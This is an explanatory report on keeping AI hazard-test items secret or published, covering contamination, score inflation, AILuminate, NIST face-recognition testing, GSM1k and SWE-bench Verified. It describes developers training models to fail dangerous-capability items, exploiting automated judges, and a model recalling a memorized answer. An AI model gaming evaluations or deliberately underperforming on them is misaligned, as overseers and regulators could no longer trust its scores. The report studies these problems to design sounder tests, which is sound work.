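# Secret and Published Test Sets in Standardized AI Hazard Assessment

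## What hazard tests are and why their questions are kept secret or published

A hazard test checks whether an AI model has a dangerous capability, such as the skill to break into computer systems, or behaves dangerously, for instance by helping a user make a poison. Developers run these tests on their own models before release, and outside evaluators run them too. In 2026 SecureBio, an organization that tests AI models for biological risk, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its biological content filters switched off. The model scored above every human expert on each of four knowledge tests, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

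Results of this kind matter because developers base precautions on them. In 2026, OpenAI judged that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the top level of the company's risk framework, in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records that the company therefore encrypts saved copies of the model and monitors the model's work even inside the company. A lower level, "High", also brings safeguards, and OpenAI applied it to GPT-5.6 Sol in cybersecurity and biology.

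Every hazard test consists of items, each of which is one question, prompt or task with its answer key or scoring rule. A threshold is the score at which a model counts as dangerous enough to trigger some duty or restriction.

### Examples from biology, cybersecurity and harmful requests

Many biology tests deal with laboratory troubleshooting, because hands-on knowledge that is rarely published is thought to be part of what holds back would-be attackers. One of them, TroubleshootingBench, appeared in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Scientists with doctorates wrote down 52 procedures they had used in the laboratory, changing several steps in any that came from a publication. They then wrote three questions for each procedure. Each question contains a realistic mistake, such as poor homogenization of a sample, and describes the failed result. The model has to find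 and correct the mistake. OpenAI gave the questions to 12 other experts and used their 80th percentile score, 36.4%, as an indicative threshold. None of the models it tested at the time reached it. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) lists several other biology tests that use planted mistakes.

Cyber tests usually use "capture the flag" challenges. The flag is a piece of text stored on a machine with vulnerable software, and the model must break in and retrieve it using a Linux computer with hacking tools. The flag serves as the answer key. In the same model card, OpenAI used more than 100 publicly available challenges, ran each one 16 times, and reported how often a model would succeed at least once in 12 tries. OpenAI used both TroubleshootingBench and the flag challenges again in its later assessment of GPT-5.5 Instant.

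Tests of harmful responses measure whether a model will comply with harmful requests. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that MLCommons, an association that runs benchmarks for the AI industry, built around 12 categories of hazard, from violent crime to defamation. In some prompts, an imagined user makes a harmful request outright, and in others the user adds a cover story, such as being a safety researcher. The test has no answer key, so a panel of language models labels each response as a violation or not, and the score is the percentage of violations. A model that refused everything would do very well on such a test but be useless, so some tests add harmless requests. BioTIER, a biology test from SecureBio, has 398 prompts that a model should refuse and 144 that it should answer. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and responded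 correctly to 99% of the safe ones.

### What a standard adds

In a standardized test, every developer's model answers the same items and is held to the same scoring rule and threshold. Most hazard testing does not meet this standard. Several companies use SecureBio's virology questions, for example, but they use different versions and scoring rules. OpenAI ran 350 questions, many with images, and reported an average human score of 40%. The developer Reflection, in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), used the 107 questions of a later version that need no images, and gave credit only when a model picked every correct statement from a list of four to ten and no incorrect one. Experts scored 21.1% on that set, so a model score of 45% would mean different things in the two reports.

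Reflection tested 13 open models on identical questions under one protocol, which makes their scores comparable. But it used its own framework to rate its model's effect on biological risk as "Limited", a rating that has no fixed relation to OpenAI's "High". MLCommons comes closer to a full standard because it grades every system from Poor to Excellent using the same cut-offs. Excellent requires that no more than 0.1% of responses be violations. The other grades compare a system with a reference score taken from the two best-scoring small open models. "Good", for example, means between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference's rate of violations. As the reference models improve, the same grade will become harder to earn.

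Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a test can only set a lower bound on a model's capability. A score of 60% on a standardized set of cybersecurity questions predicts a similar score on further questions from the same set, but real attacks do not come from that set. A low score may also mean that the testers failed to draw out the model's full capability. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, exploited 5% of a certain class of software flaws under one test set-up and 71% under a better one, on the first attempt. A score below the threshold is therefore weak evidence of safety, even if the test is perfectly uniform and its questions stay secret.

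### Three reasons to keep items secret

Developers gather more training text than anyone could read. Reflection started from 245 billion web pages for its Beam model. If one of those pages contains a test's items or discusses the answers, the model may learn them without anyone intending it. Contamination is the presence of test items, answers or close variants in a model's training data, whether by accident or design. Score inflation is the part of a score that comes from this exposure rather than from ability. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that items that merely resemble the training data can also inflate apparent capability. Keeping items unpublished prevents accidental contamination. OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench partly for this purpose, after outside experts reviewed its methods. An older test of the same skill relied on well-known published procedures.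 A model with a web browser can also come across answers during the test, so OpenAI blocked certain websites and checked the records for cheating.

The second reason for secrecy is that developers may deliberately train against the test, changing a model so that its score moves while the underlying capability or behavior does not. A developer would want a higher score on an ordinary benchmark, but on a test of dangerous capability it may want to stay below the threshold, and could teach the model to fail the items it knows are coming. Developers could exploit the scoring rules in the same way, so MLCommons also conceals the makeup of its panel of judges. A developer with a copy of the panel could filter out every response the panel would mark as a violation and reach a perfect score with a model that is still unsafe.

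Training on similar tasks, by contrast, can produce real skill. OpenAI trained one version of its model on high-school and college-level flag challenges to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. It left that version out of the college-level results, where the score would have meant little, and reported its score on the professional-level challenges.

Finally, a test question can itself be dangerous. If it is precise enough to show that a model can help build a weapon, the question and its answer key may provide some of that help. Test makers have dealt with this in two ways. One is to remove dangerous details. The makers of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public set of questions on biological, chemical and cyber weapons, filtered out sensitive information before release, according to *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier under the Frontier Model Safety Framework*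 (2025). SecureBio's virology test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Such tests measure dangerous abilities less directly. Reflection treats its virology score as evidence of relevant knowledge, not of an ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. The other way is to keep the more dangerous questions private. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) sorts its biology tests into a public group, a private group on knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses, and a private group on work that maps directly to harmful agents or to deliberate stand-ins for them. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which presents a set of biology tasks for AI agents, adopts the principle of measuring such capabilities "while minimizing information hazards".

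These reasons call for different kinds of secrecy, and the word "private" tends to obscure the differences. Keeping the items off the open web is enough to prevent accidental contamination. OpenAI could hold SecureBio's unpublished virology questions and run them itself without spoiling them, provided it kept them out of its training data, but that arrangement relies entirely on the developer's good faith. Ruling out deliberate training requires that the developer never see the items, which is difficult when the model runs on the developer's own servers and every question has to be sent there. Dangerous items can be shown to a trustworthy developer but not to the public, and they must stay secret even after the test has gone out of use, when nobody has any reason left to train on them.

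### The case for publishing, and the dilemma

Keeping test items secret also hides their mistakes. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, biological models can score well on some tests by using crude statistical cues, such as the length of a genetic sequence, without necessarily understanding any biology. People who can read the items can look for such shortcuts and for wrong answer keys. A developer facing a restriction also has a fair claim to know what the test requires. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues set out the case for complete openness, which is that any hidden component may conceal bias and favors whoever has privileged access. Advocates of this view would address contamination by steadily supplying new items. Advocates of complete secrecy reply that models can memorize almost anything, and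 that getting a true result matters more than being able to reproduce it.

Put as an argument, the conflict looks like this:

1. Outsiders can audit a result only if the test is public knowledge.
2. Developers can train against any test that is public knowledge.
3. A score is not sound if the developer could have trained against the test.
4. Therefore no test is both auditable and sound.

Auditing a result here means checking that the items and keys are correct and that the score follows from the model's answers. A score is sound if it reflects the model's real capability or behavior. Premise 2 is hard to dispute because a few hundred items are very little training data. Premise 3 is stricter than it needs to be, since a developer that could have cheated may not have. But a regulator who sees only the score cannot tell whether the developer cheated, and for a decision with large consequences,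 that uncertainty is nearly as bad as an unsound score.

A test can be partly known, and known to some people but not others, so premise 1 is mistaken in treating "the test" as one object that is either wholly known or wholly unknown. Truong and colleagues separate a test's content from its design, and the content is a collection of items that a custodian, the body that keeps the secret set, can release in part. An auditor may also read an item that the developer never sees. Ghosh and colleagues describe how MLCommons drew two sets of 12,000 prompts at random from one pool, a practice set and an official set. Anyone can read a tenth of the practice set, and developers can ask for the rest. The official set, which is used for grading, stays confidential.

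No test item can be both open to everyone and safe from being used in training. Readers can still infer a good deal about the secret items from the published ones, but only if the custodian actually divided the pool at random.

### A test for the worked examples

The worked examples in the following sections all use one invented test of 1,000 items on laboratory troubleshooting. Each item describes a procedure that contains a mistake and the problem that resulted. In one item, a scientist grows yeast overnight in a flask that stands still, and the culture comes out thin. The correct answer is that the flask needs shaking to let in air. Each answer is scored as either right or wrong. The published set has 500 items chosen at random, and the secret set has the other 500.

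A model counts as dangerous if it answers at least 60% of the items correctly, or 300 out of 500. The threshold is a round number, but it is close to current scores. On SecureBio's test of laboratory work with human pathogens, the 13 open models in the *Beam Model Technical Report* scored between 48.3% and 61%, compared with 31% for human experts. A threshold set at the experts' level would have classed all 13 models as dangerous.

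Because the draw is random, the two halves should be about equally hard. A model that can answer 600 of the 1,000 items will get about 300 right in each half, typically give or take 8. Suppose a weaker model can answer 55% of items it has never seen, but has memorized the answers to 100 of the published items from its training data. On the published set it gets those 100 right, plus 55% of the other 400, which is 220. Its score is 320 out of 500, or 64%, which crosses the threshold. On the secret set it gets about 275 right, or 55%, which is below the threshold. The inflation of nine percentage points makes this model look more dangerous than it is.

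## Deciding which parts of a test to publish

Besides dividing the invented troubleshooting test into 500 published and 500 secret items, its custodian can decide separately whether to publish the 60% threshold and the rules for marking a half-right answer. The table lists the advantages and disadvantages of keeping each part of a test secret. "Live items" are those currently used for official scores.

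| Part of the test | What secrecy gains | What secrecy costs | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose: the decision the test informs | Almost nothing | Nobody can tell whether a score bears on the decision | Publish |
| Threat model: who might misuse the model, and how | Keeps detailed attack plans from attackers | Experts cannot object that the test covers the wrong danger | Publish in outline |
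| Item specification: topics, formats, proportions | Makes look-alike training items harder to write | Outsiders cannot judge coverage | Publish topics, keep templates secret |
| Sample items | Protects dangerous details | Readers must take descriptions on trust | Publish safe ones |
| Live items | Prevents contamination and training against the test | Outsiders cannot find flawed items | Keep secret |
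| Answer keys | Same as live items, and dangerous answers do not spread | Wrong keys survive longer | Keep secret |
| Grading method | Stops developers from exploiting the grader's quirks | Developers cannot tell a wrong grade from a right one | Publish criteria and error rates, keep an automated grader secret |
| Threshold | Makes it harder to stop just short | Developers cannot plan for a duty whose trigger they do not know | Publish |
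| Results | Does not tell attackers which model would help them most | Buyers and regulators cannot compare models | Publish with a margin of error |
| Identity of the tester | Stops a developer from recognizing the tester's account and treating it specially | Nobody can look for conflicts of interest | Name the organization, conceal the accounts |

Some test makers publish the questions and hold back only the answer keys. This keeps a model from learning the answers by accident, but a developer can easily pay experts to answer 500 questions. The hard choices are whether to publish the specification, the grading method and the threshold, because keeping them secret has both large benefits and large drawbacks.

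### Private content, public design

Truong and colleagues propose, as a general rule, keeping a test's content private and making its design public. By content they mean the questions, the answer keys, the rule for matching an answer to the key, and the procedure that turns the marks into one score. By design they mean what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that its scores measure it. They follow the example of the SAT, the American college admission test run by the College Board. The College Board keeps live questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades.

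They chart five existing tests by how open their content and design are. HELM, a set of benchmarks from Stanford, is open on both. SEAL, from the company Scale AI, is the most closed on both. The SAT and the face recognition tests of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, combine private content with a more public design. Chatbot Arena, where users supply the questions and vote on the answers, is also classed as having mostly private content. None of the five fully reaches the recommended corner of the chart. Even NIST is rated only "moderate" for open design, because outsiders see little of the specific tasks.

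The proposal is unclear about whether to publish scoring rules. Truong and colleagues count scoring rules and thresholds as content, which they would keep private, but when they argue for openness they list "scoring criteria" among the things to publish. There are good reasons on each side. Truong and colleagues argue that developers can optimize for Chatbot Arena's public ranking formula without making better models. But in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, ISED, the Canadian government department that houses the country's AI safety institute, asks evaluators to disclose the formula or code behind a score, the instructions given to human graders, and the version and prompt of any language model used as a judge.

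Separating the criteria from the instrument that applies them removes most of the conflict. In the yeast example, a criterion might be that a correct answer names both the cause (too little air) and the remedy (shaking). A developer who knows this criterion can meet it only by producing right answers. But if the custodian uses a language model as judge, and the judge gives credit to any answer that mentions oxygen, a developer with a copy of the judge could find and exploit this. The custodian can publish the criterion, keep the judge secret, and report how often the judge's scores differ from those of human experts.

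### When secrecy improves behavior

Truong and colleagues cite research from economics and computer science on people who adapt to the rules used to judge them, as support for keeping test content private. The models in this research rest on different assumptions, and results from some of the models support publishing it.

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) studies an institution that announces a rule for accepting applicants. Applicants see the rule and can then raise their scores at a cost, for instance by cramming, without becoming better qualified. In one example, scores run from 1 to 100 and everyone with a true score of at least 50 is qualified. Acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant, and each extra point costs a third. If the cutoff is 50, unqualified applicants with true scores of 48 or 49 will raise their scores to get in. A cutoff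 of 52 removes their incentive to do this, because even someone with 49 would have to spend the full value of acceptance. But qualified applicants with 50 and 51 then have to spend two thirds and one third to get in, a total waste of 1 if there is one applicant at each score.

A lottery wastes less than a fixed cutoff. The institution could accept a score of 49 with probability one third, 50 with probability two thirds, and 51 or more for certain. An extra point would then never raise an applicant's chances enough to justify the effort of cramming, so nobody would cram. The institution would sometimes accept the applicant with 49 and sometimes reject the one with 50, making two thirds of a mistake on average, compared with a waste of 1 under the fixed cutoff.

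Truong and colleagues point out that drawing a new secret set for each test has a similar effect, because a developer that submits the same model twice may get different scores. However, the applicants in Braverman and Garg's model know the exact odds, so the result supports publishing how the custodian draws the items and concealing only which items are drawn. Braverman and Garg do not consider it practical to keep the rule itself secret, since information leaks over time. They also name two obstacles to lotteries. First, the law may require identical applicants to receive identical treatment, which would be a problem if two equally dangerous models got different verdicts. Second, once nobody is cramming, the institution would do better by quietly going back to a cutoff of 50, so applicants have to trust it not to.

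A second argument for secrecy is that it leads people to spread their effort over several tasks. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study every subject if they could not know which ones the examination would cover. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, model this with a worker who has two tasks and is the only one who knows which is easier. The employer can announce the weight given to each task, or commit to choosing at random between two sets of weights.

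Suppose a developer has ten units of effort to divide between safeguards for biology and for cybersecurity. Each unit earns 1 point in biology but only 0.9 in cybersecurity. If both areas count equally, the developer scores 5 by putting everything into biology and 4.75 by splitting its effort evenly, so it neglects cybersecurity. Now suppose that one area, chosen at random, will count for 80% and the other for 20%. Putting everything into biology yields either 8 or 2, and splitting yields 4.9 or 4.6. The average scores are still 5 and 4.75, so a developer that cares only about the average will still neglect cybersecurity, while one that dislikes risk will split its effort.

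Secrecy therefore helps only if the worker is averse to risk, and Ederer and colleagues prove that some transparent scheme is better if that aversion is too weak. Transparency is also better if the worker has no private knowledge about the tasks, or if the employer does not much mind lopsided effort. Secrecy works best when the worker only slightly prefers one task, because a little uncertainty is then enough to balance the effort. Their proofs cover only schemes that pay in proportion to measured performance. A large company that runs many models through many tests may not be very averse to the risk in any one test.

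The choice also depends on the size of the penalty. *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2004) compares examinations to police patrols. Suppose that a driver gains $10 by speeding on each of ten roads, and the fine is $50. With one patrol in an unknown place, the expected fine on each road is $5, so the driver speeds everywhere. If the police announce where the patrol is, the driver obeys the limit there. With three patrols in unknown places, the expected fine on each road is $15, so the driver obeys the limit on all ten. By the same logic, pupils who find learning hard learn more when they know what the examination will cover. A voluntary hazard test with no consequences resembles the single patrol, and announcing its topics may be the only way to get any work done on them. Keeping topics secret makes more sense when a bad result triggers heavy obligations.

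*Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, presents the model closest to AI testing. An evaluator wants AI systems to do well on every task that matters to society but knows only some of those tasks. The developer may know others. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. If the evaluator instead draws a task at random from a hidden list, the developer does best by preparing for everything it thinks could be on the list, which may include dangers the evaluator has never thought of.

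The benefit of secrecy depends on what the developer believes. Truong and colleagues prove that the loss to society is at most proportional to the distance between the developer's guess about the list of test tasks and the true importance of the tasks. A developer that knows a great deal and assumes the evaluator does too will prepare broadly. Secrecy achieves little if the developer correctly guesses that the list is short and predictable. Truong and colleagues also assume that the developer wants high scores and that preparing for a task brings real improvement. These assumptions are much more realistic for tests of whether models refuse harmful requests than for tests of dangerous skills.

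Every round of testing reveals part of the list. With 400 possible tasks and 40 revealed per round, the limit the researchers prove on the loss reaches half of its maximum after ten rounds. With four revealed per round, it reaches only 9% of its maximum, but scores based on so few tasks are much noisier. They also simulated 400 tasks and eight underlying skills, derived from the results of 48 AI systems on MMLU-Pro, a public benchmark. The evaluator knew only 90 of the tasks. When the draw was random, a developer with broad knowledge came close to the best outcome for society. Publishing more of the evaluator's tasks did not help. Over 200 rounds, the worst results came from revealing many tasks and rarely correcting the gaps in the list, which is how they think many benchmarks operate today. Real developers may be less calculating than the simulated ones.

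This model is in tension with the rule of private content and public design. Under that rule, the topics are part of the design and should be public, but this model depends on uncertainty about the topics, so concealing individual questions is not enough. A custodian can partly satisfy both the rule and the model by publishing a syllabus that is longer than any single test. For the invented test, the custodian could list 40 laboratory techniques and announce that each official run will cover 15 of them, drawn at random. Outsiders can then judge whether the syllabus makes sense, and developers have to take all 40 techniques seriously.

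### AILuminate: a practice set and a secret set from one pool

MLCommons's AILuminate is the most developed example of a split hazard test, with a practice set and an official set of 12,000 prompts each. Each language has its own pair of sets, and results are available in English and French. MLCommons calls the practice prompts "public", although developers have to request most of them. According to Ghosh and colleagues, both English sets contain 1,000 prompts per hazard, and three outside suppliers wrote the prompts in roughly equal shares.

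The design is almost entirely open. MLCommons publishes a definition of each hazard, instructions for graders, the grade cut-offs and the software that runs the test. It keeps secret the official prompts, the makeup of the judging panel, the data used to train the judges and the way the system combines their verdicts.

Publishing the criteria makes the shallow ones easier to exploit. For medical, legal, financial and election advice, graders check whether a response contains a disclaimer but not whether the advice is accurate. A developer that reads this can improve its grade by adding a disclaimer to every answer, without improving its advice. MLCommons has a rule discouraging techniques that raise scores without a matching gain in safety, and violations can lead to a permanent ban.

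Concealing the judges also prevents a developer with a poor grade from checking how many of its reported violations are real. This matters because Ghosh and colleagues expect the judges to be the largest source of error. They tuned the judges to miss as few violations as possible, so the judges wrongly flag many acceptable responses. Grading relative to reference models reduces the problem, since the same judges evaluate those models.

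Comparing a system's results on the two sets is also a simple way to check whether it was trained on the practice prompts. Because the prompts were drawn at random, a system that wasn't should do about equally well on both sets. A system that gives a violating response to 1% of prompts would produce about 120 violations in each set, and a difference of more than about 30 would be unlikely to arise by chance. Ghosh and colleagues do not report this comparison, so the effect of publishing the practice prompts is unknown. They did create reserve prompts, which MLCommons can add to the official set to see whether systems do worse on new ones.

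The check could be weaker because suppliers were allowed to write several variants of one original prompt, as long as the variants were not essentially the same. A random draw can put one variant in the practice set and another in the official set. A developer that trains on the first then also improves on the second, so both scores rise together. Custodians can avoid this by keeping each group of related prompts in a single set.

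### NIST: public rules and sequestered images

NIST publishes much less of the content of its face recognition tests. Its 2006 test used what NIST calls sequestered data, meaning images that researchers and developers had not seen before. NIST has been more open about procedure. Before its 2010 test, it released two drafts of the test plan for public comment and published sample images.

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (Grother and Ngan, 2017) set out the rules for a later version of the test that ran continuously. Any organization in the world could enter free of charge. The plan specified the hardware NIST would use, how developers' software had to communicate with the test program and how fast it had to run. For example, the software had to extract the features of a face within a second in 90% of cases. Developers sent in compiled software, and NIST ran it on its own machines. The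 software was not allowed to send data out or to change its behavior based on what it had already processed. If NIST detected a breach of the rules, it could stop testing all of the developer's products and describe the incident in its public reports.

After up to two initial entries, a developer could submit only once every three months, so it could not learn much about the test images by submitting many slightly different versions. NIST published the results under the developer's name. In 2019 it also reported that most of the nearly 200 algorithms it had analyzed, using more than 18 million images, varied in accuracy between demographic groups. Outsiders learned about this serious flaw without seeing the test images.

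NIST has two advantages over a custodian of hazard tests. Face recognition software is small enough for developers to hand over to NIST, so the test images never reach them. The right answer is also just whether two photographs show the same person, which leaves little room for dispute about the answer key or scoring criteria. In a test of laboratory troubleshooting, experts can disagree about what went wrong, so there is a stronger case for letting some outsiders read the items.

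### What the Canadian guidance withholds

ISED treats openness as the default. It says evaluators should always state the test's purpose and method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty in the results, and any conflicts of interest. To illustrate uncertainty, it gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly but could plausibly score between 74% and 89% on similar questions.

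ISED makes exceptions for dangerous test data, methods of breaking a model's safeguards, and items that could end up in training data. The decision to withhold material also depends on the audience. The public should get enough to understand the results. Governments and other trusted bodies can receive more sensitive material under controls, and developers may need the full details of a weakness to fix it. There is a limit to sharing these details in hazard testing, because a developer that receives the failed items can train on those items alone.

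ISED recommends holding back part of every dataset and comparing scores on the two parts to check for contamination. It doesn't specify how much to hold back but argues that the share has to be large, because developers can use the published items to generate many similar ones. The equal split in AILuminate and in the invented test is therefore convenient but has no special justification. Publishing 50 items and keeping 950 secret would still show readers what the questions look like and would give developers far less to copy.

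### Three hard cases

**A sample item that is itself dangerous.** Suppose the troubleshooting test also covers work with a dangerous virus. Publishing a realistic sample would help people who want to cause harm. ISED's solution is to describe how the evaluators made and checked the dataset and, if necessary, to publish synthetic examples. The custodian could publish the yeast item in place of the virus item, since both require the same kind of reasoning. But the published items would then no longer be a random sample. If a model scores 64% on yeast and 55% on viruses, it may have memorized the published yeast answers, or the virus questions may be harder, and comparing the scores cannot show which. One remedy is to divide the harmless items at random between the published and secret sets, use only those items to check for score inflation, and have vetted experts read the dangerous ones.

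**Developers can aim just below a published threshold.** If the threshold is 300 of the 500 secret items, the developer of a model that gets 310 right needs only 11 fewer correct answers to escape the duties that follow. Concealing the threshold would make this harder only for a while, because a developer that suspects a value between 50% and 70% could narrow the range to little more than one percentage point with four well-chosen submissions. Truong and colleagues distinguish a hidden threshold from one that the evaluator has not yet set, which developers cannot guess in the same way. But if a regulator sets the threshold after seeing the scores, people will suspect it of choosing a number to catch or spare a particular company.

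Secret items already give some protection when the threshold is public. A developer can measure its model on the published set, but the model's scores on the two sets will typically differ by about 15 items through chance. To be 95% sure of staying below 300 on the secret set, the model would have to score no more than about 274 on the published one, or 55%. Writing thousands of similar items would give the developer a better estimate, but it would still have to aim for about 56%. The regulator can also reduce the benefit of staying just below a threshold. If duties increase in several steps between 50% and 70%, a developer gains less by avoiding each step. This uses the logic of Braverman and Garg's lottery but doesn't leave any developer's verdict to chance.

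**A detailed specification can reveal the secret items.** Suppose the custodian announces that every item combines one of ten organisms with one of five mistakes, and publishes the wording template. That makes only 50 combinations, with about ten secret items for each. A developer could generate hundreds of practice items per combination, and many would be near copies of the secret ones. The College Board can publish detailed specifications because students remember only so much, but that limit does not protect a test for AI models. Before publishing a specification, the custodian can ask a few item writers who have never seen the test, or a language model, to write items from it, and then count how many closely match secret ones. If many do, the custodian should publish a vaguer version and show the full one only to auditors.

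## Measuring how much publication inflates scores

When a test's items are randomly divided into published and secret sets, evaluators can measure score inflation by comparing scores on the two sets. Suppose a new model correctly answers 320 of the 500 published troubleshooting items (64%) and 280 of the 500 secret ones (56%). Only the published score is above the 60% threshold.

Luck produces some gap between any two halves. The standard error of a score p on n items is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 2.1 percentage points for the published half and 2.2 for the secret half. The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 3.1 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the inflation is between about 2 and 14 points. The alarm from the published half is probably false, but this is not certain because the secret score's 95% interval runs from 52%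 to just over 60%.

The gap is smaller than the share of items the model has memorized. If a model can answer a share *a* of items it has never seen, and has memorized a share *m* of the published ones, its published score is *m* + (1 − *m*)*a*, and the gap is *m*(1 − *a*). Here the gap is 0.08 and 1 − *a* is 0.44, so *m* is 18%, or about 91 items. A model that could answer 90% of unseen items and had memorized the same 91 would show a gap of only 1.8 points, too small to distinguish from chance with sets of this size. A small gap in a very capable model is therefore weak evidence that its training data did not contain the published items.

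This check also affects how many items to publish. With only 50 published items and 950 secret ones, the interval around an 8-point gap would run from about −6 to 22. Custodians who want to detect inflation have to publish a few hundred items.

Few existing tests kept a randomly chosen half secret from the start, so researchers have usually built the comparison afterwards. A gap in scores between the published and secret sets may then mean only that the secret set was harder.

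### A fresh matched set: GSM1k

GSM8k is a set of grade-school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced a secret counterpart, GSM1k, to find out how much of the models' success on GSM8k came from exposure to its problems. Human writers, working without language models, saw three GSM8k problems at a time and wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing the writer's answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed the quality checks. The team kept the 1,205 whose answers best matched GSM8k's in size, because models make more mistakes with large numbers.

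Three checks suggested that GSM8k and the new set were about equally hard. People shown four GSM8k problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Fourteen people given 15 minutes solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems and 4.36 new ones. Two models that predate GSM8k did about equally well on both sets. These checks are coarse. With 14 people, a difference of nearly one problem could be luck, and very weak models may solve too few problems for a difference to show.

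The largest drops from GSM8k to GSM1k were about 8 points. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, but the best models of the time showed little or no drop. Phi-2 lost 6 points and still solved more than half of the new problems, so its GSM8k score overstated a real skill. Zhang and colleagues think the strongest models had learned to reason well enough that exposure hardly mattered. This fits the formula above, under which a model that solves 95% of new problems can gain at most 5 points, even if it has memorized every published one.

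Many reports still give an older figure of 13% for the largest drop, including Tom's Guide's *AI models are getting better at grade school math* and Scale AI's web summary of the work by Zhang and colleagues. The 8-point figure comes from the final version, which Zhang and colleagues posted in November 2024. They had promised to publish the problems by June 2025, and Scale AI's *gsm1k* dataset is now online, so it can no longer serve as a secret set.

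A fresh set can also mislead if its makers choose items by how a particular model performs. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, describe two models that each solve half of all tasks. If the test makers keep only the tasks that one model fails, that model looks far worse than the other. A custodian who discards secret items because a current model finds them easy would create the same false gap between the published and secret scores.

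### Statistical tests of wording and order

A language model assigns a probability to every piece of text, and it tends to assign a higher probability to text from its training data. Zhang and colleagues calculated the per-character probability each model assigned to the GSM8k questions and compared it with the model's drop in score from GSM8k to GSM1k. The rank correlation was 0.36, where 1 means perfect agreement between the two rankings.

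The exceptions show why this method cannot replace a secret set. Math-Shepherd, a model trained for mathematics, had one of the largest drops in score but assigned the questions a relatively low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it learned the solution steps indirectly, from another model used in its training. The Llemma models assigned the questions a high probability and showed almost no drop, although their developers had found a few GSM8k problems in the training data. Developers can also inflate scores without a leak, by collecting training data that resemble the test or by releasing whichever version of a model scores best on it.

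The order of the items provides a cleaner test. This order is usually arbitrary, so a model that has never seen the published file should not assign it a higher probability than any other order. A custodian can join the 500 published items together in their published order, measure the probability the model assigns to the whole text, and repeat this with 99 random orders. Without exposure, the published order would have only a 1% chance of being the most probable of the 100. Unlike the wording test, this test does not depend on how ordinary the questions sound. But it misses a model that saw the items one at a time or in shuffled order, and a developer that deliberately trains on the items can easily shuffle them. Both tests require access to the model's probabilities, which a custodian may have to request from the developer, and neither measures how many points the exposure added to the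 score.

### Splitting items by date

A model cannot have trained on items created after its training data were collected. A tester can therefore compare the model's scores on items from before and after that date, if the items are reliably dated.

Most of the evidence comes from SWE-bench, a public test of whether models can fix real bugs in open-source software. Each task includes a bug report and the project's files from before the fix. The model writes a change to the code, and hidden tests check whether the bug is gone. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) presents a similar test made from newer bugs. One agent solved 43.2% of the SWE-bench tasks, but the best agent on the new tasks solved 19.25%.

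Memory alone may not explain that 24-point gap, because the new tasks may also be harder. A comparison within the new tasks is more informative. Agents solved 22.96% of those from projects that also appear in SWE-bench and 18.89% of those from other projects, even though the familiar projects contain more code. Familiarity with a project thus seems to add about four points, and perhaps more if larger projects are harder. The other 20 points could come from memory of the old fixes or from the greater difficulty of the new tasks, and the split by date cannot separate the two.

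*SWE-rebench* (2025), which presents another collection of newer tasks, adds two causes of inflation that don't involve memorized answers. Developers tune the software around a model, including its prompts and retry rules, on SWE-bench tasks. Some also run an agent several times and report only the best result. To measure exposure, custodians have to use the same software and number of runs for the secret and published sets.

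### OpenAI's analysis of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024 after having three experts review each of 1,699 tasks. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it, citing faulty tasks and contamination. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives separate evidence for each problem.

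The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limitations in the models. It selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked the problems they reported. The reviews found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. For example, one set of tests looks for a function called get_annotation, a name the bug report never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description left out. One task describes a single bug, but its tests cover three. Another 5.1% had other kinds of flaws.

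The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which were ones that a strong model had trouble with. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of all 500, and there may be more among the 362 that OpenAI did not audit. That is already well above the earlier estimate of 5–10% given in *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that runs the test. Flaws of this kind lower the score of a model that has memorized nothing, and they are not evidence of contamination.

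The first evidence of contamination came from GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks require a setting called edit_only, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the setting was added to the software around version 4.1 or 4.2.

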